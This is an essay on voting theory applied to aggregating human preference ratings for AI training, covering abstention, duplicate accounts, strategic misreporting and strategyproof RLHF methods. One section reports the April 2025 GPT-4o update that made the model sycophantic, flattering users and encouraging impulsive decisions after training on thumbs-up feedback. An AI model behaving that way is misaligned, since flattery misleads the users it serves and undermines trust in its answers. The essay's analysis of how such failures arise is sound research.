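Judgements are least independent when one person votes twice. A rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by submitting extra copies of her ballot under other names. Conitzer and colleagues note that false-name-proofness matters for voting over the internet but not for a faculty meeting where people raise their hands. By the same reasoning, it should matter more when anonymous users click on the better of two answers than when the raters are contractors whose employer checks their identity.

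Additive rules are vulnerable to this kind of cheating because casting a ballot never gives a rater a worse result. A second ballot therefore can't hurt her either, and it may help. If 60 raters prefer A and 40 prefer B, one of B's supporters can put B ahead by 61 to 60 with 21 extra accounts.

*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) shows how much these two properties together restrict a voting rule. If someone submits a copy of an existing ballot, false-name-proofness requires the new result to be no better than the old one by that ballot's ranking, and participation requires it to be no worse. When rankings are strict, the result must therefore stay the same.

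A duplicate ballot then changes nothing, whether it comes from a fake account or from another person who honestly agrees. In the 23-rater toast example, the nine BCA ballots would have the same effect as one. The rule's result depends only on which orders occur, not on how many people hold them, so it can't count a majority. Bonifacio and Fioravanti also prove that no such rule for picking a single winner from unrestricted rankings can treat all alternatives alike.

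Allowing rules to use lotteries adds few options. Bonifacio and Fioravanti restate a 2008 theorem of Conitzer's, which uses a stronger condition that covers extra ballots with different rankings. A rule that meets this condition and treats all voters and all responses alike must, with some fixed probability, pick a response at random. The rest of the time, it draws two responses at random and picks the one every voter prefers, or tosses a coin if they disagree. The 23 raters disagree about every pair of toasts, so each toast would win with probability one-third. A developer who wants the result to depend on how many raters prefer each response has to check identities or accept some risk from duplicate accounts.

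### Should some raters count for more?

If raters make independent errors and the developer knows how accurate each one is, the best rule for choosing between two responses is a weighted majority. A rater who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). This is 1.10 at 75% accuracy and 0.20 at 55%, so the more accurate rater counts about five and a half times as much. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that AI developers might also give less weight to raters whom others have influenced. The participation proof still holds with fixed positive weights, since they only multiply each rater's cost by a constant.

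Weights that depend on the ballots are harder to justify on this ground, because a rater's answers can change how much other raters' answers count. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, estimate how attentive each chatbot user is and keep only the labels of those who seem careful. They show users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If careful readers prefer the stronger model's answer 70% of the time, someone who picks it only half the time is probably clicking at random.

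That inference relies on users having similar tastes. Someone who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's plainer style would look inattentive, and the filter could discard her labels. Her choices also affect the estimate of how common careless users are, which affects whether other people's labels are kept. Cai and Li assume in their main analysis that the stronger model has the same average win rate for every user, but they suggest grouping users when this doesn't hold.

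Correcting for correlation directly is harder still, and the results so far are discouraging. Kohli tried weights based on the correlations between AI judges' errors, which closed about a fifth of the gap to independent voting on one data set but did worse than a plain majority on another. Hossain and colleagues built a selector that uses a small set of trusted labels to choose among voting methods, and it chose plain majority on all eight outside data sets. The no-show effect in the two-rater example may be rare in practice, because few developers can estimate shared errors well enough to use the rule that causes it.

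The data needed to estimate correlations between individual human raters often don't exist. HelpSteer3-Preference's annotators form over 20 million possible pairs, but at most five people judged each item, so at least 98% of those pairs never judged the same released item. A developer could still estimate correlations within groups, such as people who work for the same supplier.

A discount for correlation is also hard to defend when raters agree because they share values. Suppose 30 of 100 raters belong to the same religious community and their answers about it have a correlation of 0.5. The formula would count them as about two people. That might be reasonable if they had all copied the same chatbot, but if they were reporting what they believe, it would remove most of their influence on the questions that concern them most.

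## Who abstains in practice, and how much does it change the result?

Under several aggregation rules, a rater can gain by withholding an honest ballot. Whether raters do so is a separate question, and most people missing from preference data are missing for other reasons. Four cases are worth keeping apart:

- Nobody asked her. A developer hires a few dozen or a few thousand raters, and everyone else whom the model affects is absent by default.
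- She didn't bother. A chatbot user sees the thumbs-up button and ignores it.
- She was unsure. A contractor skips a question about tax law because she can't tell which answer is right.
- She expected a better result without her ballot. This is the motive that the participation property removes.

No published study seems to have observed a rater in AI training abstaining to shift the outcome. Research on strategic raters concerns false answers and is mostly theoretical. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses labelers who misreport to pull the final policy towards their own preferences. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose adjusting labelers' weights over time so that labelers do best by answering honestly, but they test the scheme only in simulation.

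Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) write in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that misreporting is "not a major issue for chatbots and other present AI platforms". They expect it to matter more as AI systems make decisions over which people openly compete. They give no data for the remark, which doesn't cover abstention. Still, it is plausible that neither misreporting nor abstention is a major issue at present, since a contractor may never use the finished model and doesn't know the running scores.

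### Low turnout is the normal case

Most results in social choice theory assume that everyone affected votes. Meir (2025), in *Tyranny of the Minority in Social Choice*, argues that partial participation is the norm and that theorists should model abstention at least as carefully as strategic voting. He reports turnout from 1–14% in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on public spending, to 73% on US company boards. He cites an estimate that even on those boards, more than 3% of decisions would flip if every member voted.

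In his running example, 60% of a population prefers A and 40% prefers B. B wins if its supporters turn out at more than 1.5 times the rate of A's. They might do so because they are better informed or find voting easier, even if nobody abstains strategically.

As with skipped questions, the harm depends on who is missing. Suppose 2,000 raters split 1,100 to 900 in favour of A. If 201 of A's supporters stay away, B wins. If instead each rater stays away with a probability of 10%, regardless of opinion, about 200 people are again missing. But A's expected lead is then 180, with a standard deviation of about 13, so A is almost certain to win. Meir recommends checking voting rules against both the worst possible set of absentees and a random one, and finds that researchers rarely do this.

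People may abstain even under a rule with the participation property, which ensures that voting can't hurt the voter. One vote seldom changes a large election, so even a small effort can outweigh the expected benefit of voting. In almost all the models of strategic abstention that Meir reviews, only a tiny fraction of a large population votes, including under rules that satisfy participation.

Asking a few people individually avoids some of this, because if a developer picks three people at random, each has real influence and a good reason to answer. Hired raters are in a similar position and are also paid to answer. But three people drawn from Meir's population will choose B about 35% of the time, and five people, the most that judged any pair in HelpSteer3-Preference, will choose it about 32% of the time. These figures also assume that the people are drawn at random from everyone affected,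 and contractors are not.

### Leaving the choice to raters who know more

A rater who wants the same result as the other raters can still have a reason to skip. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) showed that a poorly informed voter may do better to abstain, even if voting takes no time, effort or money and she thinks one option is more likely to be right.

Suppose two responses, X and Y, give different doses for a medicine, and only one is correct. An expert rater knows which. A second rater thinks X is correct with probability 2/3, and a coin toss settles ties. If the second rater abstains, the expert picks the correct response. If she votes for X, her vote makes no difference when X is correct, but when Y is correct it creates a tie, and the wrong dose wins half the time. Her vote therefore raises the chance of error from zero to 1 in 6.

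Adding a less accurate rater can make the majority less accurate even when the other raters sometimes make mistakes. Three independent raters who are each right 90% of the time reach a correct majority 97.2% of the time. If a fourth who is right 60% of the time joins them, accuracy falls to about 93%. Her vote matters only when the others split two to one and she sides with the one, creating a tie. The odds are 9 to 1 that the two are right in such a split, so an equally weighted vote from her helps only if she is right more than 90% of the time.

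This is compatible with the participation property, since her ballot never moves the result to the response she ranked lower. But she wants the correct response to win, and the other raters' votes contain information about which one that is. The curse also depends on equal weights, which standard Bradley–Terry fitting uses. With the log-odds weights for independent errors, her vote would have a weight of 0.41 and each of the others a weight of 2.20, so she could never overturn their majority.

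*Aggregating Information by Voting* extends the argument to voters whose expertise varies continuously, so that everyone leans at least slightly towards one option. Many still abstain because their peers are more likely to vote for the better option than the worse one, so a vote that changes the outcome is more likely to be a mistake. *The Swing Voter's Curse*, Fey and Kim's (2000) comment on the original paper, deals with an error in that paper's analysis, but the calculations above don't depend on that analysis.

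People seem to follow this logic at least roughly. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009) reports an experiment that varied how much voters knew, the number of voters and the number of committed partisans. Participants acted as if they understood the curse, though their adjustments were incomplete and differed between individuals. Turnout and margins of victory still stayed close to the theory's predictions.

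*On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) finds that if voters respond strongly enough to how close they expect a race to be, the more popular candidate wins with a probability that approaches one. It suggests that convincing voters that their votes could be decisive is less likely to help with the swing voter's curse, because those voters abstain out of doubt about their own competence.

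Raters who abstain for this reason rely on someone better informed to answer. If a prompt's only rater skips it, the reward model ranks the responses using what it learned from other prompts, and that ranking may be better or worse than her guess.

### Answering without an opinion

Many raters who could reasonably skip give an answer anyway. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched the PRISM data set for people who had scored the same chatbot reply more than once. One annotator gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

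Researchers found 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged, from their own reading of each case, that the person had no real preference in 25 of them (57%). That share applies only to ratings that were already inconsistent, not to all ratings. The researchers recommend offering an "unsure" option and not penalising raters who use it.

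Random answers shrink the gap between two responses' scores, but skipped questions don't. If 100 raters split 80 to 20, the fitted gap is 1.39 points. If another 100 with no opinion skip the question, the gap stays the same. If they click at random instead, the count becomes about 130 to 70 and the gap falls to 0.62. The order of the two responses is unlikely to change, but the reward model learns a milder preference than the first 100 raters expressed.

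Cai and Li build this into their model of chatbot users, who have neither an incentive nor an obligation to judge carefully. If a share p of the population prefers the first response, a user picks it with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

where η measures her attentiveness. At η = 1 her choices follow the population's preferences, and at η = 0 she is tossing a coin.

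### When two votes decide the winner

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, measured how few missing votes could change a Bradley–Terry ranking. They studied public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors' votes rank AI models. Because testing every possible set of missing votes would take far too long, they estimated how much deleting each vote would change the gap between two models. They then deleted the votes whose removal would most reduce the leader's advantage and refitted the scores to confirm that the order had changed.

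| Leaderboard | Judges | Votes deleted to change the top model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI models | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | people | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | people | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI models | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

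The two Chatbot Arena votes were both losses for GPT-4-1106-preview, the second-ranked model, against models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have an outsized effect because a vote's pull on the scores is proportional to the difference between the actual result and its predicted probability. If a model has a predicted 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls 19 times as hard as a win.

Neither vote compared the two leading models, so honest answers about other pairs decided which of the two leaders came first. The same mechanism hurt the fiftieth rater in the invented toast example, who was asked only about B and C. If these two voters preferred GPT-4-1106-preview to the model that led, GPT-4-0125-preview, they would have done better if both had abstained. The data don't show which model they preferred.

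These are worst-case figures, because the researchers chose which votes to delete. They also concern evaluation, not training. When deleting two votes can swap the leaders, the leaders are almost tied. In training, a strong drift penalty would reduce the effect of such a swap.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. It also includes only six models, so it is less likely to contain closely matched ones.

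The same technique can apply to training. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how individual pieces of feedback affect a reward model and uses the estimates to detect biased labelers. Adding up the estimates for one rater's feedback would roughly show what her absence would change, without retraining the model.

### Removing half the raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested what happens when the missing raters share a tendency. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators scored, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator, they divided the variance of her scores within a theme by the variance expected from the same number of prompts drawn at random from all those she rated. A ratio near one means her scores vary about as much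 within a theme as they do overall.

They then split the annotators at the median ratio. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that gap, or 6.6 points, although the abstract presents the full 13.2 points as the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators.

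To see whether the majority label changed, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the score was above 50. Compared with draws from all annotators, 17 prompts changed label when only the consistent half could vote, and 11 changed when only the inconsistent half could. The paper's headline figure is that filtering flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts, but the appendix doesn't make clear how that percentage relates to the two counts.

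The consistent half may not give the better labels. An annotator who rates a question about how phone tracking works as harmless, but a request to track an ex-partner as very harmful, will have widely spread scores within the privacy theme. The ratio could mark her as inconsistent because she pays attention to detail. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a high ratio as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but they leave open whether filtering on it improves a reward model.

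They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency. A developer who filtered on inconsistency would therefore not remove a recognisable social group, but would still shift the labels towards stricter judgements of harm.

### Feedback from whoever clicks

Product feedback comes only from users who choose to give it. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

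OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Training already combined several signals, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

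The safeguards shared a weakness with the training signal. Before launch, OpenAI tested the model with a small number of users, and such tests measure, among other things, the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The results looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI launched it because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

The case doesn't show that missing raters caused the problem. OpenAI doesn't say how many users click the buttons or how they differ from those who don't, and flattering answers might have scored higher even if everyone had clicked. But self-selection could easily make such a problem worse. Suppose 400 of 1,000 users enjoy a flattering answer and 600 prefer a candid one. If 5% of the first group click thumbs-up and 2% of the second click thumbs-down, the developer sees 20 approvals and 12 complaints.

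It also shows that people can lose influence without abstaining. To the extent that the primary signal came from raters' judgements, those raters had less influence after the update, although they had done nothing differently. The participation guarantee for summed losses doesn't cover this, because it compares two fits in which everyone else's weight stays the same.

### Asking a chosen public

OpenAI selected the participants for its collective-alignment survey of August 2025. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For every prompt, they ranked four responses and explained their choices, in their native language if they wished. One response came from GPT-4o, and OpenAI generated the other three to cover a range of realistic opinions.

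A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to OpenAI's Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an AI model turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the changes, deferred others and set the rest aside.

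OpenAI doesn't mention training a reward model on the rankings. A participant's ballot therefore affected the outcome through an AI model's interpretation and the company's discretion, without a fixed aggregation rule. Nobody could check this process for a no-show effect, because there is no way to tell what it would have produced without that ballot. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

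People OpenAI didn't invite had no say. Participants also had to be able to read English, which OpenAI lists as a source of selection bias. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

### When a badly served group leaves

Absence can also lead to more absence. If a model serves some users badly, they may stop using it and giving feedback. The next version, trained without them, will probably serve those who remain in their group even worse. Hashimoto and colleagues analysed this loop in 2018 for systems that repeatedly retrain on data from their own users. They proposed a training method that limits the model's loss on the worst-served group above a certain size, without needing to know who belongs to it.

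In a simple version, 60 users prefer plain answers and 40 prefer warm ones. Each round of training produces the two styles in proportion to the number of users who prefer them. Each group then loses a share of its users equal to half the share of answers in the style it dislikes.

| Round | Prefer plain | Prefer warm | Share of warm answers in the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 40% |
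| 1 | 48 | 28 | 37% |
| 2 | 39 | 19 | 33% |
| 3 | 33 | 13 | 28% |
| 4 | 28 | 8 | 22% |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 17% |

Both groups lose the same number of users in each round (12 in the first), which is a larger share of the smaller group. If the model always gave the more popular style instead, nobody in the majority would leave, but half of the remaining minority would leave each round. After five rounds, about one in 50 of the remaining users would prefer warm answers.

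None of these users leaves to influence the outcome. Each time a member of the minority leaves, the next model gets worse for those who remain, and an aggregation rule with the participation property would not stop them from leaving. New users could slow or stop the decline, especially if they don't know how the model treats people like them. RLHF may also start the loop, since Wojtowicz and colleagues list the down-weighting of minority groups among its known problems.

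The loop occurs only if the people who give feedback also use the product. Contractors keep rating as long as a developer pays them, so a dissatisfied group of users can leave without changing the contractors' data. The developer avoids the spiral but cannot tell from the ratings that those users have left.

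## Does a rule that rewards honesty also reward taking part?

A rater who expects a poor result from an honest ballot can stay away or submit a false one. A rule has the participation property if staying away never helps her, and it is strategyproof if a false ballot never helps her. A rule can have either property without the other, and under several rules with the participation property, raters can still gain a lot by lying.

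Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three raters score a response from 0 to 10. The first thinks it deserves a 3, and the other two give it a 6. If the developer averages the scores, honest reports give 5, but the first rater can pull the average down to 4, closer to her own view, by reporting 0. If she stays away, the average rises to 6.

| First rater | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
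| Reports 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Reports 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Stays away | 6 | 6 |

Averaging satisfies participation, because a rater's honest score always moves the average towards itself, so she loses by leaving. But she can gain by exaggerating, because a more extreme score moves the average further. Exaggerating has no effect on the median, which doesn't depend on how far from the middle her score lies.

This holds as long as she only wants to bring the median closer to her own rating. It can fail if the developer uses medians to choose between responses. Suppose she rates X at 6 and Y at 5, while the other two raters give X a 4 and a 9, and Y a 7 and an 8. Y wins with a median of 7 to X's 6. If she reports 10 for X, its median rises to 9 and X wins. The number of raters also matters. With two scores, 3 and 6, the usual median is the midpoint, 4.5, and the rater whose true score is 3 can lower the median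 to 3 by reporting 0.

Even under a strategyproof rule, a rater can do worse by voting honestly than by not voting. Suppose a developer replaces response A with response B only if at least ten raters have judged the pair and more than half prefer B. Nine have voted, six of them for B, so A stays. A tenth rater who prefers A then votes honestly. Her vote brings the total to ten, and B wins by 6 to 4. If she had not voted, A would have stayed. The rule is still strategyproof because, for any fixed number of raters, nobody gains by voting falsely.

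Under a strategyproof rule, no one can do better by submitting a dishonest ballot than an honest one. If abstaining always had the same effect as submitting some ballot, no one could do better by abstaining either. But under the quorum rule, every ballot counts towards the ten, so no ballot has the same effect as abstaining.

### Burying the front-runner

Under the Borda count, a rater never does worse by taking part, but can sometimes do better by lying. In the 23-rater toast example, nine raters' true order is BCA, and B loses to C by one point. If two of them report BAC instead, C loses two points and A gains two, which puts B one point ahead of C.

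| The nine BCA raters | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All report honestly | 20 | 24 | 25 | C |
| Two stay away | 20 | 20 | 23 | C |
| Two report BAC | 22 | 24 | 23 | B |
| All nine report BAC | 29 | 24 | 16 | A |

Each of the two needs to give only one false answer out of three, saying that they prefer A to C. If they don't take part instead, C wins by a wider margin. But the lie can backfire if too many raters try it, because when all nine report BAC, A wins, and A is their last choice.

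*Distributional Preference Learning* concludes that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences, because a reward model fit to balanced data ranks options in Borda order. A reward model trained on the false ballots above would score B highest.

To exploit this, a rater needs to know roughly how the others will vote. Conitzer and colleagues note that raters may have less reason to lie if they lack information about one another or about the rule. But they don't think developers should rely on this, and they compare relying on it to keeping a computer secure by hoping nobody finds out how it works.

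Changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem either. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three responses can win, the only strategyproof rules that always pick a single winner are dictatorships, in which one rater's favourite always wins. Participation is much easier to achieve, and Borda satisfies it.

### Merging rankings doesn't help

Lederer shows that a rule that outputs a whole ranking mostly doesn't have more room to reward honesty than one that outputs a single winner, even though a ranking contains more information. Such a rule is strategyproof if no false ballot brings the output ranking closer to the rater's true ranking in Kemeny distance.

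Lederer also requires anonymity, which means that it doesn't matter who submitted which ballot, and unanimity, which means that if every rater puts X above Y, so does the output. No rule has all three properties if there are five or more responses and an even number of raters, or if there are four responses and the number of raters is a multiple of four.

The proof uses a SAT solver, as the work on Moulin's theorem did. With five responses and two raters there are 14,400 profiles. The formula has about 228,000 variables and 59 million conditions, but the solver showed in less than a minute that no rule satisfies them all. A second run covered four responses and four raters. Lederer extends both results by adding responses at the bottom of every ballot and by replacing each rater with several copies, which is why the theorem covers numbers of raters that are multiples of two and four. The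 shortest written proof found for the first case is more than 20 pages long, so a separate proof-checking program, Isabelle, verified the whole theorem.

The three properties can be compatible when the number of raters is odd. The computer search found rules with all three for four responses and three or five raters. But a second impossibility result shows that, with four responses and three or more raters, no strategyproof rule always follows the majorities when they form a consistent ranking. A developer who used one of the rules from the search would therefore sometimes have to publish a ranking that contradicts a clear majority order.

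With suitable tie-breaking, the Kemeny rule is strategyproof for three responses but not for four. In Lederer's example, five raters report ABCD, CDAB, DBAC, BCDA and ADCB, and the Kemeny ranking is DABC. The fourth rater's true order, BCDA, disagrees with that ranking on four of the six pairs. If she swaps her first two responses and reports CBDA, three rankings tie for the fewest disagreements. If the tie-break favours rankings that start with C, the output becomes CDAB, which is closer to her true order.

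| Fourth rater | Output | Disagreements with her true order |
|---|---|---|
| Reports BCDA (true) | DABC | 4 |
| Reports CBDA (false) | CDAB | 3 |
| Stays away | ACDB or DACB | 5 |

The output in the last row depends on how the tie-break orders A and D, but both possible rankings are further from hers than the honest result. This is what the participation guarantee for Kemeny rankings requires.

Her lie also loses her a pair, because the honest output ranked B above C, as she does, and the new one doesn't. In earlier work that Lederer cites, Bossert and Sprumont showed that under the Kemeny rule, any false ballot that gains a voter some pairs also loses her at least one that the honest output ranked her way. If the pair she loses matters most to her, she is better off telling the truth, even though the lie increases the number of pairs ranked her way.

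### How much a lie can gain

Knowing that a lie sometimes helps doesn't tell a developer how tempting it is. Lederer measures this with the incentive ratio. Let u be the number of pairs on which the output agrees with a rater's true ranking. The incentive ratio is the largest possible value of

$$\frac{u(\text{output after her best false ballot})}{u(\text{output after her true ballot})}$$

over all profiles and all raters. A ratio of 1 means that the rule is strategyproof. If a rater can go from no agreement at all to some agreement, the ratio is infinite.

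The same fraction can measure abstention if the numerator uses the output when she doesn't take part. The last column of this table shows that version, which isn't part of Lederer's analysis.

| Rule | Lying, m responses | Lying, 4 responses | Lying, 9 responses | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda and other scoring rules | infinite | infinite | infinite | 1 |
| Kemeny | between m(m−1)/2 − m and m(m−1)/2 | 2 to 6 | 27 to 36 | 1 |
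| Minimal Compromise | m − 2 | 2 | 7 | 1 |

By this measure, a rater under any of these rules never does worse by taking part than by abstaining, but she can sometimes do better by lying. Lying lets her move her support to wherever it has the most effect, while abstaining only removes it from the responses she likes.

For the Kemeny rule with nine responses, Lederer constructs a profile in which the honest output agrees with one rater on only one of the 36 pairs. If that rater swaps two neighbouring responses on her ballot, she breaks a tie and gets a ranking that agrees with her on 27 pairs. If she does not take part, the output agrees with her on at most one pair.

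An infinite ratio can come from a small gain. It means that a rater who disagrees with the output on every pair can improve it, but in many of Lederer's constructions for scoring rules, she gains only one pair. Under plurality, a lie can never gain her more than m − 2 pairs. Under Borda, in some profiles she gains about m²/4 pairs, or roughly 20 of 36 with nine responses. All these figures are worst cases, and Lederer doesn't estimate how often a rater could gain anything.

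The Minimal Compromise rule orders responses by the worst position any rater gives them. Among unanimous rules that score each response by how often it appears in each position, none has a lower incentive ratio. A step in Lederer's proof also shows that adding a rater's honest ballot never moves the output further from their ranking.

The drawback is that the rule ignores how many raters share an opinion. If 99 raters put a response first and one puts it last, it gets the lowest possible score. In the toast example, every toast is last on somebody's ballot, so all three tie and the tie-break decides the whole ranking.

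### When raters can exaggerate

Rankings don't record how strongly a rater prefers one response to another. If a method tries to estimate that strength, raters can lie about it too. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* analyses this problem for raters whose reward for a response is a weighted sum of known features, such as warmth or length. Each rater labels a fixed set of pairs, and the developer wants the policy with the highest social welfare, which is the average reward across the k raters.

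The paper shows that one strategic rater can ruin the result of Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing method that estimates the raters' rewards and maximises their average. In its example with eleven raters, ten put a weight of 0.1 on warmth. Response A has almost one unit of warmth, so it is worth about 1 to them in total. The eleventh rater cares only about wit. Response B has a trace of wit and almost one unit of alliteration, which nobody cares about.

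She claims to put a weight of 1, the maximum, on alliteration. If B has slightly more alliteration than A has warmth, B now has the higher reported total, and the developer chooses a response that is worth almost nothing to anyone. This happens only because the other raters' preferences are so weak that one maximal claim outweighs all ten. If they had each put a weight of 1 on warmth, her claim would not have changed the result.

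The paper counts a rater as honest if her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, which means she sometimes picks the response she likes less. The developer infers the strength of her preference from how consistently she chooses, so a rater who always picks the response she prefers would seem to feel more strongly than she does. Under this definition she is exaggerating, even though most people would call her careful.

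Making the method strategyproof can reduce social welfare just as much. The paper proves that, in the worst case, the social welfare of any strategyproof method is at least (k − 1)/k below the best possible, on a scale where the best policy gives each rater about 1. The proof treats each response as a candidate in an election, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. By that theorem, a strategyproof method must either always follow the same rater or always choose between the same two responses.

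Suppose a dictatorial method follows the first rater, who values A at 1 and B at 0.99, while the other raters value B at 1 and A at 0. The method picks A, and with ten raters, average welfare is 0.1 instead of almost 1. If a method can only choose between two fixed responses, both may be nearly worthless to everyone. The bound also covers methods that choose at random, and collecting more labels doesn't help. But it describes the worst case, and a dictatorial method would do well if all the raters wanted the same thing.

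### Taking the median of the raters' rewards

The paper's own method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, avoids this bound by making a further assumption about what the policy can do. An MLE is a maximum-likelihood estimate, here of one rater's feature weights. The method has five steps:

1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each rater's labels to estimate how much weight she puts on each feature.
2. Draw a confidence set around each estimate, which is a range of weights consistent with her labels. The set is wide for features that hardly varied in the pairs she judged.
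3. Pick one set of weights from each rater's confidence set and take the median for each feature. Repeat this for every possible combination of picks.
4. Value each policy by the reward it would earn under the least favourable of those medians. This is the pessimistic step.
5. Choose the policy with the highest value.

The further assumption is that the policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others, anywhere between a minimum and a maximum. If the developer knew every rater's weights exactly, the best policy would push each feature to its maximum if that feature's median weight were positive and to its minimum if the median were negative. With an odd number of raters, this amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature. Each vote has only two possible results, so nobody gains by lying. With an even number, the developer has to use one of the two middle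 weights as the median rather than their midpoint, which a rater could move by exaggerating, as in the example with scores of 3 and 6.

Real responses often violate this assumption. A policy can't easily make its answers much more detailed without making them longer, so a rater who likes detail but dislikes length would have to weigh one against the other. The votes on the two features would no longer be separate.

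Because the developer has to estimate the weights, the method is only approximately strategyproof. With probability at least 1 − δ, a rater's gain from misreporting is at most

$$C\,\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where d is the number of features, n is the number of labels per rater, and C is a constant that the paper doesn't specify. The factor κᵢ is small if rater i's pairs are informative about every policy the method might choose. Halving the bound takes four times as many labels from each rater. With 32 labels, the upper estimate of the average for HelpSteer3-Preference's annotators, and only ten features, √(d/n) is already about 0.56.

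If all raters are honest, the paper bounds the shortfall in social welfare by

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; C\,k\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}\;\max_i \kappa_i^*$$

where κᵢ* measures how well rater i's pairs cover the best policy alone. The first term shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second term grows with k, so if the developer doubles the number of raters, each of them has to supply about four times as many labels to keep it from rising.

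The first term relies on the median weight being close to the average weight when there are many raters. This is true for symmetric distributions of weights, but the proof also applies it to skewed ones, where it can fail. Suppose 60% of raters put a weight of −0.1 on humour and 40% put a weight of 1 on it. The average is 0.34, so the best policy for social welfare is as funny as possible. The median is −0.1, so the method makes the policy as serious as possible, however many raters the developer hires. The paper's claim that the method converges to the optimal policy therefore needs an extra condition. The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, which is also why it fails to account for a large minority with strong preferences here.

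### Can an honest rater lose by joining?

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines strategyproofness by comparing different reports from a fixed set of k raters. Under this definition, a rater can change how she labels her pairs, but she can't skip them or leave. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover abstention, and whether the rule also rewards taking part has to be checked separately.

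With exact weights, a rater is never worse off for joining. Adding her moves the median weight for each feature towards hers or leaves it unchanged, and never moves it past hers. A feature can therefore switch from its minimum to its maximum only if she wants more of it, and from its maximum to its minimum only if she wants less.

The pessimistic step invalidates this argument when her labels give little information about her preferences. Suppose humour is the only feature, and the policy can set it anywhere from −1 (none) to +1 (as much as possible). Two raters have weights of 2 and −1, and they have supplied enough labels for the method to estimate those weights almost exactly. The method sets humour to +1 whether it takes the median to be the midpoint of the two weights, 0.5, or the higher weight, 2.

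A third rater joins, whose true weight is 1. The method estimates her weight correctly, but the confidence interval runs from −1 to 3 because the responses in her pairs were about equally funny. The median of the three weights could therefore be anywhere from −1 to 2. The least favourable median is −1 for a funny policy and 2 for a serious one. Both policies have a negative worst-case value, so the method sets humour to 0, which has a worst-case value of zero. Joining lowers her reward from 1 to 0.

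| Third rater | Possible medians | Humour | Her reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays away | 0.5 | +1 | 1 |
| Labels honestly | −1 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Exaggerates, interval from 3 to 7 | 2 | +1 | 1 |

The first row uses the midpoint of the two middle weights. If the method used the lower one instead, the same thing could happen to a fourth rater who joined three others with weights of −3, 1 and 2.

Honest labelling is the worst of her three options. Exaggeration protects her because it moves the whole interval above zero. The paper also reports this effect, and shows that raters who follow their best strategies may overstate their weights but never reverse them. This is consistent with the paper's bound on the gain from lying, which is loose for raters whose pairs are uninformative.

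This example shows that an honest rater can lose by taking part. With a single feature, her loss is limited if her interval contains her true weight. If the whole interval lies on one side of zero, joining can't hurt her, because adding a positive weight never turns a positive median negative. If the interval includes zero, she loses at most its width, which halves when she labels four times as many pairs of the same kind.

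A similar limit seems plausible with several features, but it doesn't follow directly, and nobody seems to have published a proof. With several features, the confidence sets are ellipsoids, in which uncertainty about one feature can depend on another, so the method can't find the least favourable median one feature at a time. It is also unclear how often real raters would lose in this way, since the paper is purely theoretical.

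## Which social choice properties should an aggregation rule for AI training have?

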